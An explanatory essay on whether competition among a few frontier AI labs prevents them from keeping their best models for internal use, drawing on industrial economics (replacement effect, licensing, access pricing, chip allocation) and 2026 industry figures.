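# Whether competition among a few leading AI labs stops any of them keeping its best systems to itself

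## What it means for an AI lab to hold back its best system

A frontier lab is a company whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the best in the world. In late 2026, the frontier labs are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Other developers, including DeepSeek in China, publish models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it. The leading labs mostly keep the parameters of their best models on their own servers, and outsiders use the models by sending requests and getting answers.

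Few companies can join this group, because a leading model takes enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run AI models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of a single frontier training run at close to $1 billion. Economists call a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react an oligopoly. The AI market is an unusual oligopoly because the sellers have a use for their own products. Unlike a carmaker, which has little need for ten thousand of its own cars, a lab can use its newest model for its own coding and research the day training ends, without telling anyone outside the company.

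Labs earn money from outsiders in three main ways. People pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant. Software developers pay for API access, which lets their programs use a model, according to how much text the model reads and writes. Labs also sell products built on their models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and repairs software, and Claude Cowork, which does longer office tasks. Unlike Google and Meta, which also have large advertising businesses, OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them.

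In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before listing its shares, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. About 11,900 customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Computing and infrastructure cost 55% of that revenue. A year earlier they had cost twice what the company took in, and Anthropic has since signed agreements, some of them conditional, worth up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centers over the coming decade, according to the Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic needs paying customers to cover costs of that size, but it warned investors that customers might spend less or switch to cheaper or open-source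 models, as the Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as using AI to speed up the development of better AI. Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without this. A lab can therefore both sell access to its best model and use it to develop better ones, and it has to decide how to divide the model between the two.

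### Forms of withholding

A lab withholds a finished system when it does not offer it to outsiders, or offers it only late, only to a few, or only in a weaker form. Critics call this "hoarding", which presumes a motive. A lab may hold a model back because it has not finished testing it, thinks it is dangerous, or does not want competitors to have it. These cases look much alike from outside, though outsiders can sometimes observe how much of the system reaches them.

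The mildest way to hold back a system is to delay its release, which every lab does to some degree. Labs spend months testing and refining the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini before releasing them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it held back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers expected that model's release to be months away.

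A stricter lab can offer gated access, where only vetted customers get the model or some of its abilities. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which let chosen organizations use a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could fix their own systems early. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient because, they argue, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

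A lab can also hold back its best system by releasing a weaker version to the public. Labs train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests and add content filters. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Labs have an ordinary reason for this, since they know their employees but not most of their customers. But the internal copy may also get permissions that no customer has, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code or launching training runs. Employees may then be able to do far more than customers with the same underlying model.

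A lab can also share a model's output without releasing the model. OpenAI has done something like this in mathematics, where an unreleased model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of problems. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models at all. One idea under discussion, summarized in Business Today's *Stop training new models* (2026), is to give outsiders access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications instead. People who receive a proof can use it, but they cannot ask the model a different question, because the lab chooses the questions.

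The last way to hold back a system is to use it only internally. A modest example is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserves for its own engineers. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the system is not yet doing any work. An internally deployed system counts as finished here because it already does useful work.

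The order of severity is rough, because a long delay can shut people out for longer than an access restriction that ends early, and one model can pass through several of these stages in turn. Two measures of time are therefore useful. Holding time runs from the day a lab has a working model to the day outsiders can use it. The hidden lead is how far the lab's best unreleased system is ahead of its rivals' best systems. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a competitor finishes an equally good one in March. The holding time is six months and the hidden lead is two months. A lab could hold back a model for years and have no hidden lead if its rivals were also holding back equally good ones.

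### Why it matters even if AI spreads slowly

Someone who expects AI to change the economy only gradually might not be concerned by this. The best-known case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity and separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar pattern in generative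 AI, which 40% of American adults were using in August 2024 but which accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That survey is now two years old, but their argument does not depend on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when labs develop it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

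In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor rank the concentration of power in a very large company that deploys AI as a bigger problem than AI accidents. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan's slides of the same title, for a World Bank audience, include the line "Worry about unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence". As remedies, the two propose competition, open model releases and wide availability of AI for defense. They also object to "AI organizations", large and complex groups of AI agents that a developer controls and runs alongside ordinary organizations instead of placing agents inside them. A lab that keeps its best system to itself and uses it in-house comes quite close to that description.

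The argument that AI will spread slowly is less reassuring when a lab uses its best system internally. That argument relies on many organizations having to change their habits before AI can do much. Internal deployment requires change at only one organization, whose staff built the system, and there is no buyer to persuade or contract to negotiate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for misuse, observing that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organizational adoption. It seems to apply also to a lab that uses its own model, at least for work on computers the lab controls.

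Narayanan and Kapoor have replies to this, and some are good. To turn a better model into power over markets or governments, a lab must act outside its own walls, where regulators, clinical trials and wary customers slow it down. Much of an industry's know-how is also unwritten and sits in firms the lab does not own. These replies hold up well for medicine or law, but less well for software and AI research, where the lab already has the code, the chips and the test results. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in a note to their guide, where they write that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Recursive self-improvement is also the plan that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's prospectus.

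Their other reply would be that the gap is small. In the 2026 essay they say frontier capabilities are "at most a few months" ahead of publicly available ones, citing open-weight models and widespread API access. But both reasons concern models that outsiders can already use, and neither covers a model that no outsider has touched. The insiders who spoke to Mills describe unreleased models far more powerful than anything their companies sell, but they are anonymous and offer no measurement, so their accounts don't settle the size of the gap either.

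Outsiders also cannot easily find out when a lab is holding back its best system. When a company sells a system, users complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals. They also found gaps in each of the main frontier AI laws and proposals as of January 2026, so the law does not make up for the missing signals, and much depends on competitors. California's SB 53 asks for quarterly summaries of internal use but includes no independent means of verifying them. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have let regulators enforce it only once a company released a system externally.

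### Three things rivalry might do

Competition might force a lab to release its best model. If a rival sells something better, customers switch, and the lab must put its best model on sale or lose the income that pays for the next one. Signs of this would be labs holding models only briefly before release and launching soon after a rival does.

Competition might instead shorten the time a lab has its best system to itself, without forcing the lab to sell access. Competitors work on similar hardware with many of the same ideas, so they could build an equal system within a few months. The public would still have no access, but no single company would stay ahead for long.

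Competition might also limit what a lab can do with a system it keeps to itself. A lab whose model is very good at finding software flaws gains less from it if competitors' models have already found the same flaws and the software's owners have fixed them. A lab that tries to take over another industry faces firms with capable AI of their own. Even a long lead may not remove this limit if the other systems are good enough for the task, though a lead of a few weeks may be enough for some purposes.

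These are easily confused but differ in practice. If five labs each kept an equally strong system for internal use, their hidden leads over one another would be close to zero, but nobody outside would have access to any of those systems. A lab could also answer every rival launch within days, but always with a weaker version of the system it uses internally. Its release record would look like proof that competition works, even though it had never released the full system.

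Competition that forces a lab to release a model also leaves less time to test it. AI Frontiers describes the months before release as a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers get similar models. Some of the employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will choose profits over safety. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which is true, so a long delay before release doesn't guarantee that a lab is being cautious.

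People who write about AI policy disagree on how far to trust competition, partly because they want different things from it. *Radical Optionality* describes a view that competition among AI companies will by itself reward safety and responsible development. That view concerns how carefully companies behave and barely addresses who gets to use the finished system. The essay also names the libertarian writer Adam Thierer as an advocate of "permissionless innovation", with government largely confined to enforcing existing laws and encouraging industry self-regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor want competition because it disperses power, but they expect it to do badly on safety unless regulators step in, and they cite the American meatpacking and steamboat industries as precedents.

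Others doubt that the competition is healthy. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator accepts that AI is a normal technology and focuses on the cloud companies that rent out computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of that market. He proposes non-discrimination rules and, if necessary, structural separation, much as American lawmakers once regulated the railroads that carried coal. AI Frontiers expects market forces to fail on security, because protection against the most capable state hackers costs more than any one company will pay and some of the work benefits competitors just as much.

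Kwon and Casper treat competition as a cause of withholding. They argue that where crossing some threshold of capability gives a decisive advantage, companies have strong incentives to deploy their most capable systems internally, for uses too valuable or too risky to expose. Competition is also supposed to force labs to release their best systems. Which effect it has depends on whether a lab gains more from selling its best model or from using it internally.

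## Why competition can push labs to sell their best models

A lab that finishes a better model usually already sells an older one. Some of the new model's customers would have kept paying for the old one, so the launch raises the lab's income by less than the new model's sales. The difference depends largely on how many customers would otherwise have switched to a competitor.

### The replacement effect

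Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared how much a monopolist that nobody can challenge gains from an invention with how much an inventor gains by licensing it to competing firms. The invention in his model cuts the cost of making each unit of a product. If the monopolist earns a profit of P before the invention and P′ after it, it gains P′ − P. The competing firms earn no profit beforehand, because competition has pushed their price down to cost. The inventor charges them a royalty on every unit and, if the cost saving is large enough, collects the whole of P′.

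For example, suppose buyers take 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price, and an invention cuts the unit cost from $60 to $10. A monopolist used to charge $80 and sell 20 units, for a profit of $400. With the new method it charges $55 and sells 45 units, for a profit of $2,025, so the invention adds $1,625. An inventor who licenses the method to competing firms gets the full $2,025. The $400 difference is the profit the monopolist was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new business partly replaces its old one. If the invention cuts the cost only to $50, the inventor can charge a royalty of at most $10 a unit, since firms can go back to the old method. The inventor then earns $400, while the monopolist gains $225. Arrow proved that the monopolist gains less whatever the size of the saving.

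Arrow used "monopolist" to mean a company that keeps everyone else out, and frontier labs don't fit that description. He considered a temporary lead that a newcomer could overturn with its own innovation to be closer to competition.

Deciding whether to release a model differs from deciding whether to invent one, because the lab has already paid for training. It gains from a release if having the new model on sale would raise its profit by more than the release costs. A rival's launch cuts the profit the lab would make with or without the new model, though usually by different amounts. Suppose the old model earns 400 a month, the new one would earn 500, and a release costs the equivalent of 150 a month. Without a strong rival, releasing adds only 100, so the lab waits. If a rival then launches a strong model, the old model would earn only 100 and the new one 350. Releasing now adds 250, so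 the lab goes ahead, though it earns less than it did before the rival's launch.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues argue that firms level with a rival earn little and innovate to escape the competition. Stiffer competition may discourage a firm that is well behind, because it expects to gain little from catching up. By the same reasoning, labs that are nearly level should feel the most pressure to release their best models, and a lab with a long lead should feel less.

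Arrow's ranking is also less reliable for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* examines a new product that partly competes with an old one. In one of its models, a monopolist selling both has more reason to innovate than a newcomer competing with the old product's seller, provided the new product is the better of the two. This is probably because the monopolist can set both prices, while the newcomer faces a rival who will cut the price of the old product. A new AI model is closer to this case than to a cheaper production method. Arrow therefore shows that a single dominant lab has something to lose by replacing what it already sells, but not that it would keep its best model to itself.

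### Rent dissipation

Labs can also lose sales of their own products when they sell models to companies that compete with them. Cursor, a code editor that uses models from several developers, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. A lab that sells a model to a company like Cursor earns fees for every request, but some of Cursor's users might otherwise have bought the lab's own coding tool.

Companies in other industries have licensed technology to their competitors for decades. Texas Instruments earned more than $1.8 billion in royalties between 1986 and 1993, about as much as its total net income in those years, and chemical companies license their processes to firms that then sell the same plastics. Arora and Fosfuri (1999) tried to explain why in *Licensing the Market for Technology*. (Economists usually cite the revised version, published in a journal in 2003.) The older view was that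 inventors do best by using their inventions themselves, since every licensee is a new competitor.

Arora and Fosfuri split the effect of a license on the seller's profit into two parts. The revenue effect is what the licensee pays, and rent dissipation is the profit the seller loses on its own products because it has a new competitor. When one company owns the only technology and is the only seller, rent dissipation is normally larger than the revenue effect, because an industry earns the most in total when it has a single seller, so the company does not license. When there is another established seller, that seller bears part of the loss, while the company that grants the license collects the whole fee.

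In this invented example, each of two labs has a strong model and can either keep it for its own products or sell access to other companies. The figures are profits.

| | Lab B keeps its model | Lab B sells access |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps its model | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 6, B earns 13 |
| Lab A sells access | A earns 13, B earns 6 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If Lab B keeps its model, Lab A earns 10 by keeping its own and 13 by selling. If Lab B sells, Lab A earns 6 by keeping and 8 by selling. Lab A earns more by selling whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both sell and each earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if neither had sold. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

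If one company owned both labs, it would keep both models, because it would earn 20 by keeping both, 19 by selling one and 16 by selling both. When Lab A sells alone, it gains 3 and Lab B loses 4. An owner of both labs would care about that loss, but Lab A has no reason to when the labs have different owners, and so the models reach outsiders.

The table's figures are chosen to make the point, but a textbook market produces the same pattern. Suppose the price is $120 minus $1 for each unit on sale, production is free, and each firm chooses how much to sell given what the others sell. One firm alone earns $3,600. Two firms earn $1,600 each, three earn $900 each and four earn $576 each. If a monopolist licenses one newcomer and collects all of the newcomer's profit as a fee, it earns two shares of $1,600, or $3,200, which is less than before. But if one of two established firms does this, its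 earnings rise from $1,600 to two shares of $900, or $1,800, while the other established firm's fall to $900. The other firm then does best by licensing too, which raises its earnings to two shares of $576, or $1,152.

In general, licensing is profitable if 2π(N + 1) is greater than π(N), where π(N) is the profit of each firm when there are N of them. Arora and Fosfuri also examined a market where only one firm has a technology to license and the others make a similar product. That firm may license too, because the others still bear part of the loss from the added competition. The same reasoning applies to a lab that is ahead of everyone else, since its rivals only need to compete for the same customers, even if they have no equally good model to sell. The argument gets weaker as the gap between the leader's product and theirs grows.

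### When two outcomes are stable

Selling can cost money for contracts, support staff or the computing power needed to serve customers. Suppose these costs reduce what a lab earns by selling alone from 13 to 9, and the rest of the table stays the same. If Lab B keeps its model, Lab A now earns 10 by keeping its own and 9 by selling, so it keeps. If Lab B sells, Lab A still earns 6 by keeping and 8 by selling, so it sells. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both labs keep their models and one where both sell, because in either case neither lab gains by changing course alone.

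In the textbook market, too, a firm's best choice can depend on what the other firm does. If a license costs $220 to arrange, an established firm that licenses alone ends up with $1,580, less than the $1,600 it would have kept by not licensing. If the other firm is already licensing, it gets $932 by licensing too and $900 by holding out. Arora and Fosfuri found the same thing in their fuller model, where for some costs and market conditions each firm licenses if the others do but not otherwise.

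In this situation, whether labs sell depends on their expectations and history as well as on how many labs there are. If one lab badly needs cash and starts selling, the other may follow, and once both sell, neither wants to be the first to stop. Labs that face this choice repeatedly can also punish each other for selling, which makes it easier for both to keep withholding their best models.

Arora and Fosfuri found that firms license more when a license costs less to arrange and when the seller can keep more of the buyer's profit. Firms with little or no production of their own also license more because they have few or no sales to lose, and their presence can lead producers to license more too. OpenAI and Anthropic differ somewhat because they sell their own products, but a lab without a popular app should be more willing to sell access than one with hundreds of millions of users.

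The other factor is how similar the products are. A licensee makes the same variety as the company that licensed it, so if each company's product is distinctive, the licensee mostly takes customers from that company. If the products are alike, it takes customers from the whole industry, while only the original company collects the fee. Arora and Fosfuri therefore predict less licensing where products differ more. They report that this pattern holds in the chemical industry, where companies license widely in petrochemicals, pulp and paper, and air separation, and much less in pharmaceuticals and organic chemicals. For AI, this would mean that labs sell most readily while customers see their models as interchangeable. A lab with one exceptional ability would have more reason to keep that ability inside its own products.

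Licensing doesn't always leave a firm better off. Critics of the American chemical company Union Carbide complained that its generous licensing of a plastics process had hurt its own profits and the rest of the industry's. *I Never Promised You a Rose Garden*, an analysis of licensing contracts, found that companies which licensed out valuable technologies had slower growth in market share and asked for stronger payment terms in return. This is only a correlation, and companies already losing market share may have been keener to license. Still, it suggests that rent dissipation, the profit a firm loses to the competition its licensing creates, is a real loss which companies anticipate.

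AI labs have an advantage over most sellers of technology because they can sell the use of a model without handing it over. Arrow pointed out that information is hard to sell because a buyer can't judge its worth without seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. A buyer could also copy and resell it. Without legal protection, Arrow wrote, an owner could keep an effective monopoly only by using the information privately, though someone else might make better use of it. API access avoids much of this problem because customers can try a model on their own work and pay by use without receiving its parameters. That makes selling cheaper and safer, which leads to more selling in Arora and Fosfuri's model. The protection is imperfect because a competitor can still use a model's answers to train its own model.

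### When integrated firms supply a rival

A vertically integrated company makes an input and also uses it to serve its own customers. Mobile phone operators are the usual example. They own networks and sell phone plans, and they may also sell network access to "virtual" operators that have no network and compete with them for subscribers. A lab that sells both an API and a coding tool is in a similar position, so the economics of phone networks is a reasonable guide to such labs.

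Brito and Pereira (2010), in *Access to Bottleneck Inputs under Oligopoly*, give three reasons why two such companies might supply a newcomer when a monopolist wouldn't. Refusing doesn't keep the newcomer out if the other company supplies it. The company that supplies the newcomer loses only some of the customers the newcomer wins, because the rest come from the other company. And if the newcomer will enter anyway, each company is better off being the one that gets paid. In their model, two established companies each quote an access price, and the newcomer accepts one offer or neither. All the firms then set retail prices for customers spread around a circle, who prefer the product nearest to them. The newcomer sits halfway between the two established companies, and a single number sets the distance between those two.

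The outcome depends only on how far apart the two companies are. At some distances, both want to supply the newcomer even though both would be better off without it, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. At others, the newcomer gets in and the companies aren't in a dilemma, and at others still, both refuse to supply it. Letting the newcomer in doesn't always lower prices. The supplier earns an access fee on each of the newcomer's customers, so it may raise its own retail price to send customers there, and both companies' prices can end up higher than before.

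In *Wholesale access in multi-firm markets*, Ordover and Shaffer (2007) also find that competition between several integrated firms doesn't guarantee access. In their model, the outcome depends on whether the firms' inputs are alike, whether the newcomer takes customers from all of them in proportion or mainly from some, and whether it can commit to how it will position its product. The last two matter for a company that builds on a lab's model. A legal research tool takes few customers from any lab's own products, but a general coding assistant takes many from the labs with popular coding tools. A company that starts with legal research also can't easily commit to staying in that market.

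If a newcomer does get in, the integrated firms may not undercut each other until the access price falls to cost. *Upstream Competition between Vertically Integrated Firms* (Bourreau, Hombert and colleagues, 2010) proves that this can happen even when two identical integrated firms compete on price and offer an identical input, at the same cost to both, to a newcomer that must buy from one of them. Those conditions normally lead to a price war.

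Suppose Lab A sells model access to an app company at a good profit, and both labs also sell apps of their own. If Lab A raises the price of its own app, some of the customers it loses will move to the app company, which pays Lab A for every request. Lab A therefore charges more for its app than it otherwise would, which benefits Lab B. If Lab B undercuts Lab A and wins the app company's business, Lab A no longer has that reason to keep its app's price high and will cut it. When Lab B would lose more from this tougher competition than it would gain in access fees, it makes no offer, and Lab A goes on charging the app company the monopoly price. Bourreau and colleagues call Lab B's benefit the softening effect, which doesn't require any agreement between the labs.

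The softening effect is strong when the final products are close substitutes, and it matters more when the newcomer is inefficient and so buys little. In Bourreau and colleagues' example with linear demand, the monopoly price can hold only above a certain degree of substitution. They point out that Ordover and Shaffer used the same example but considered only lower degrees of substitution, and so missed this outcome. Pricing access at cost is also a possible outcome in every case, but the two integrated firms earn more under the monopoly price.

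When Bourreau and colleagues drop the assumption that somebody will supply the newcomer, the outcome depends on how efficient the newcomer is. A very efficient newcomer gets access at cost. A fairly efficient one whose product is close to the incumbents' may get it at the monopoly price. An inefficient one can end up with no supplier, because its fees wouldn't make up for the retail customers it would take. In AI, this would mean that the app companies most at risk of refusal are the weak ones. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company can be weak simply because it is new.

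This seems to conflict with Arora and Fosfuri, in whose model similar products lead to more licensing. Part of the explanation is how the buyer pays. In their model the buyer pays a lump sum, so the seller has no reason to compete less hard with it afterward. In Bourreau and colleagues' basic model the buyer pays for each unit. Labs charge for API use by the amount of text, so the softening effect could well apply to them. The two results also measure different things. Lab A still sells access to its model at the monopoly price, but that price keeps the customer from competing hard.

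In the theory, a fairly simple fix is for a company that sells only the input, with no retail product, to join the market. It has no softening effect to protect, so it will undercut any price above cost. Bourreau and colleagues show that the monopoly price then disappears, provided firms tend to match each other's price rises. Cloud companies that host open-weight models come fairly close to this role. They can push down the price of access to a model as good as the best open one, but not the price of a better model that only one lab has.

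### How good a model gets sold

In most of these theories, the technology is fixed, and a company either sells it or keeps it. But a lab can also sell a version weaker than its best. Competition then affects how good that version is, and a profit-seeking lab stops improving it when the next improvement would bring in less money than it costs.

Suppose a rival's best public model is at level 10 on some scale, and a lab has built one at level 14. Compared with matching the rival, selling a level 11 model would earn the lab 40 more, level 12 would earn 65 more, level 13 would earn 75 more and level 14 would earn 80 more. A stronger model also costs more to release, because it takes more computing power to serve and gives competitors more to learn from. If these costs are 10, 22, 40 and 65, the lab's net gain is 30 at level 11, 43 at level 12, 35 at level 13 and 15 at level 14. The lab therefore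 sells a level 12 model and keeps its level 14 model to itself.

If the rival launches its own level 12 model, the lab's level 12 model no longer stands out. Suppose extra revenue and cost both depend on how far the lab is ahead of the rival's public model. The same calculation now favors selling level 14, the lab's best model, so the rival's launch leads the lab to release it. By then the lab may have a level 16 model in-house, which would still be two levels ahead of what it sells.

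So competition pushes a lab to match what its rivals offer the public, which may be well short of what any of them could offer. If the rivals are also holding back their best models, the public can get steadily better models while every lab keeps a stronger one for itself.

Whether a lab sells its best model depends on how fast the extra revenue from each improvement falls. If customers will pay almost as much for the last step as for the first, the lab will sell it. This might happen where a small improvement lets a model finish a job that others can't, which makes the second-best model useless to the buyer. Prices from the summer of 2026 suggest that labs think they can charge a lot for the last few steps. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running the full set of tests used by Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models,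 cost $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, then among the strongest models, and $712 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI. Before July, GLM-5.2 had scored about five points below the best closed model, on an index where the third-ranked model that month scored 57. An eightfold difference in cost for a few points gives a lab a strong reason to sell its top model. But these are list prices, which don't show how many customers paid them or what it cost to serve the model.

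### Who pays for a release, and what openness models cover

Taboga also offers a rough check on the claim that rivals bear much of the cost when a company puts a strong model on the market. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model near the frontier that it priced like a frontier product and planned to publish with open weights. From the close on July 15 to the close on July 17, shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell 35.1% and 17.1%. Futures contracts tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have AI labs but also other large businesses, barely moved.

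This fits the theory quite well, since the heaviest losses fell on the companies most like Moonshot. Zhipu and MiniMax sold similar models and little else. But the evidence is weak. It covers a few days when companies were also reporting earnings, investors were revaluing chip stocks and the conflict between the United States and Iran was flaring up again. Taboga treats the figures as descriptive and doesn't claim that Kimi K3 caused them. The futures also trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a small number of buyers and sellers may be setting the price.

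Taboga argues more broadly that open-weight models move profits around the industry without removing them. Customers usually buy a service, which includes reliable computing capacity, a contract they trust and software that fits their work. Established labs already have these, while a newcomer with an equally good model may not. Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve everyone. On this view, a lab with a strong sales network and loyal customers loses less when it sells access to a competitor, because the competitor is buying only part of what customers pay for. But that lab is also under less pressure to answer a rival's release with its own best model.

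*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal economic model of how open an AI developer chooses to be. It includes a developer, a company that adapts the developer's model into an application, and a second developer that arrives later with a competing model. The first developer sets a fee and decides how much information and tooling to publish. Publishing more makes its model easier to adapt, which increases use today. Some of what it publishes also makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt. But the more the application company uses the first developer's model, the better it gets at working with it, which makes switching less attractive.

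How quickly the application company learns determines what the developer does:

- If it learns little, the developer charges a high fee and publishes everything, making what money it can before the customer leaves. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that leaving is harder. This is Defend.
- If it learns a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage heavy use and can afford to publish more again, because experience now ties the customer to it. This is Dominate.

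Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger, so it is a poor guide to how much competition a developer faces. A developer might publish everything because it has given up on keeping its customers. Xu and colleagues also describe an "openness trap", which can occur when a regulator requires full openness from a developer that would have chosen Dominate. The newcomer can then become so attractive that the developer gives up on keeping the customer and raises its fee. The higher fee can reduce adaptation by more than the added openness increases it. The trap can disappear if the application company can carry its experience over to the newcomer's model.

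Meta and OpenAI have chosen how open to be model by model. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then in 2026 offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. OpenAI kept its leading models closed while also releasing open-weight ones. A company can therefore be very open with a model that is not its best.

Xu and colleagues don't try to explain that choice. They hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, and their developer has no stronger version in reserve. They describe related work by Qiu and colleagues on how a regulator's definition of "open source" affects what a developer releases, and by Liu and colleagues on companies that build products on open models. Both studies also look at how others adapt a model that the developer has made available.

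The openness trap does apply here in one respect. A developer forced to concede one term of a sale can change another, and in Xu and colleagues' model it raises the price. If competition or the law forced a lab to offer its best model, the lab could likewise meet the requirement by setting a price that almost nobody would pay.

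## Why a lab may gain more by using a model in-house

A lab can use a model in-house and sell it at the same time. The gains from in-house use therefore give it a reason to withhold the model only if selling it would reduce those gains, for example by taking up scarce chips or helping competitors catch up.

### Scarce computing power

Each customer request occupies chips that the lab could otherwise use for research. A lab that wants the most from its chips serves customers only while an hour of chip time earns more from them, after all costs except the chips, than it is worth in the lab's own work. An extra hour becomes less valuable in either use as the lab does more of it, because the lab serves the best-paying customers and runs the most promising experiments first.

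Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips. If it uses S thousand of them for customers, the last chip-hour earns 12 − 0.1S dollars. If it uses R thousand for research, the last chip-hour is worth 8 − 0.05R dollars. With 60,000 chips serving customers and 40,000 doing research, the last hour is worth $6 either way, so the lab has no reason to move any chips. The split changes when either value does:

| What happens | Chips for customers | Chips for research | Value of the last chip-hour |
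|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60,000 | 40,000 | $6 |
| A new model doubles the value of research use only | 30,000 | 70,000 | $9 |
| A new model doubles the value of both uses | 60,000 | 40,000 | $12 |
| A price war takes $3 off every hour sold | 40,000 | 60,000 | $5 |

A better model leads a lab to shift chips from customers to research only if it helps the lab's research more than it helps customers. A rival's launch can make a release more worthwhile, but if it also drives prices down, the lab earns less from each hour of chip time it sells, and research becomes more attractive by comparison.

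Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Such cuts reduce what a lab earns per chip-hour only if prices fall faster than costs. A lab that learns to process five times as much text per chip, for example, earns the same per chip-hour after a fivefold price cut.

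A lab has the most reason to hold back its largest models, because they use the most chip time per job. Suppose a lab's strongest model needs five chip-hours for a job that customers will pay $20 for, and a smaller model needs one chip-hour for a job worth $7. The strong model earns $4 per chip-hour and the small one $7. If a chip-hour is worth $6 in the lab's own research, the lab sells the small model and keeps the strong one in-house, even though customers would pay nearly three times as much per job for it.

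Nobody outside the labs knows what an hour of research computing is worth to them. A former frontier lab researcher interviewed for Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. By comparison, Anthropic took in $1.82 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, going by the costs The Indian Express reports. That average understates the revenue from computing used to serve customers, because some of the spending went on research, but the true figure would have to be more than five times higher to match the guess. If every chip used for research returned ten times its cost, Anthropic should have been moving chips away from customers as fast as it could. Its large sales suggest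 that the ratio applies only to the best research uses, or that the company needs cash now and can't wait for the returns from research.

The trade-off between serving customers and doing research also depends on chips being scarce. If the lab in the example could rent any number of chips at $4 an hour, it would use 80,000 for customers and 80,000 for research. If research became twice as valuable, the lab would use 120,000 chips for research and still use 80,000 for customers. Labs can't expand this freely in the short run because they have to book much of their capacity years ahead. They can over several years, so a lab that expects its research to become more valuable has a strong reason to contract for more chips now.

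### AI that speeds up AI research

The value of a chip-hour in research depends heavily on how much of the research a model can do. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a blog post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code as they used to.

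These are Anthropic's figures about itself, and eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as much useful code. Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time on a research project, and the rest goes on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes about 74% as long as before, so research speeds up by about 36%. Even instant coding would speed it up by only 43%.

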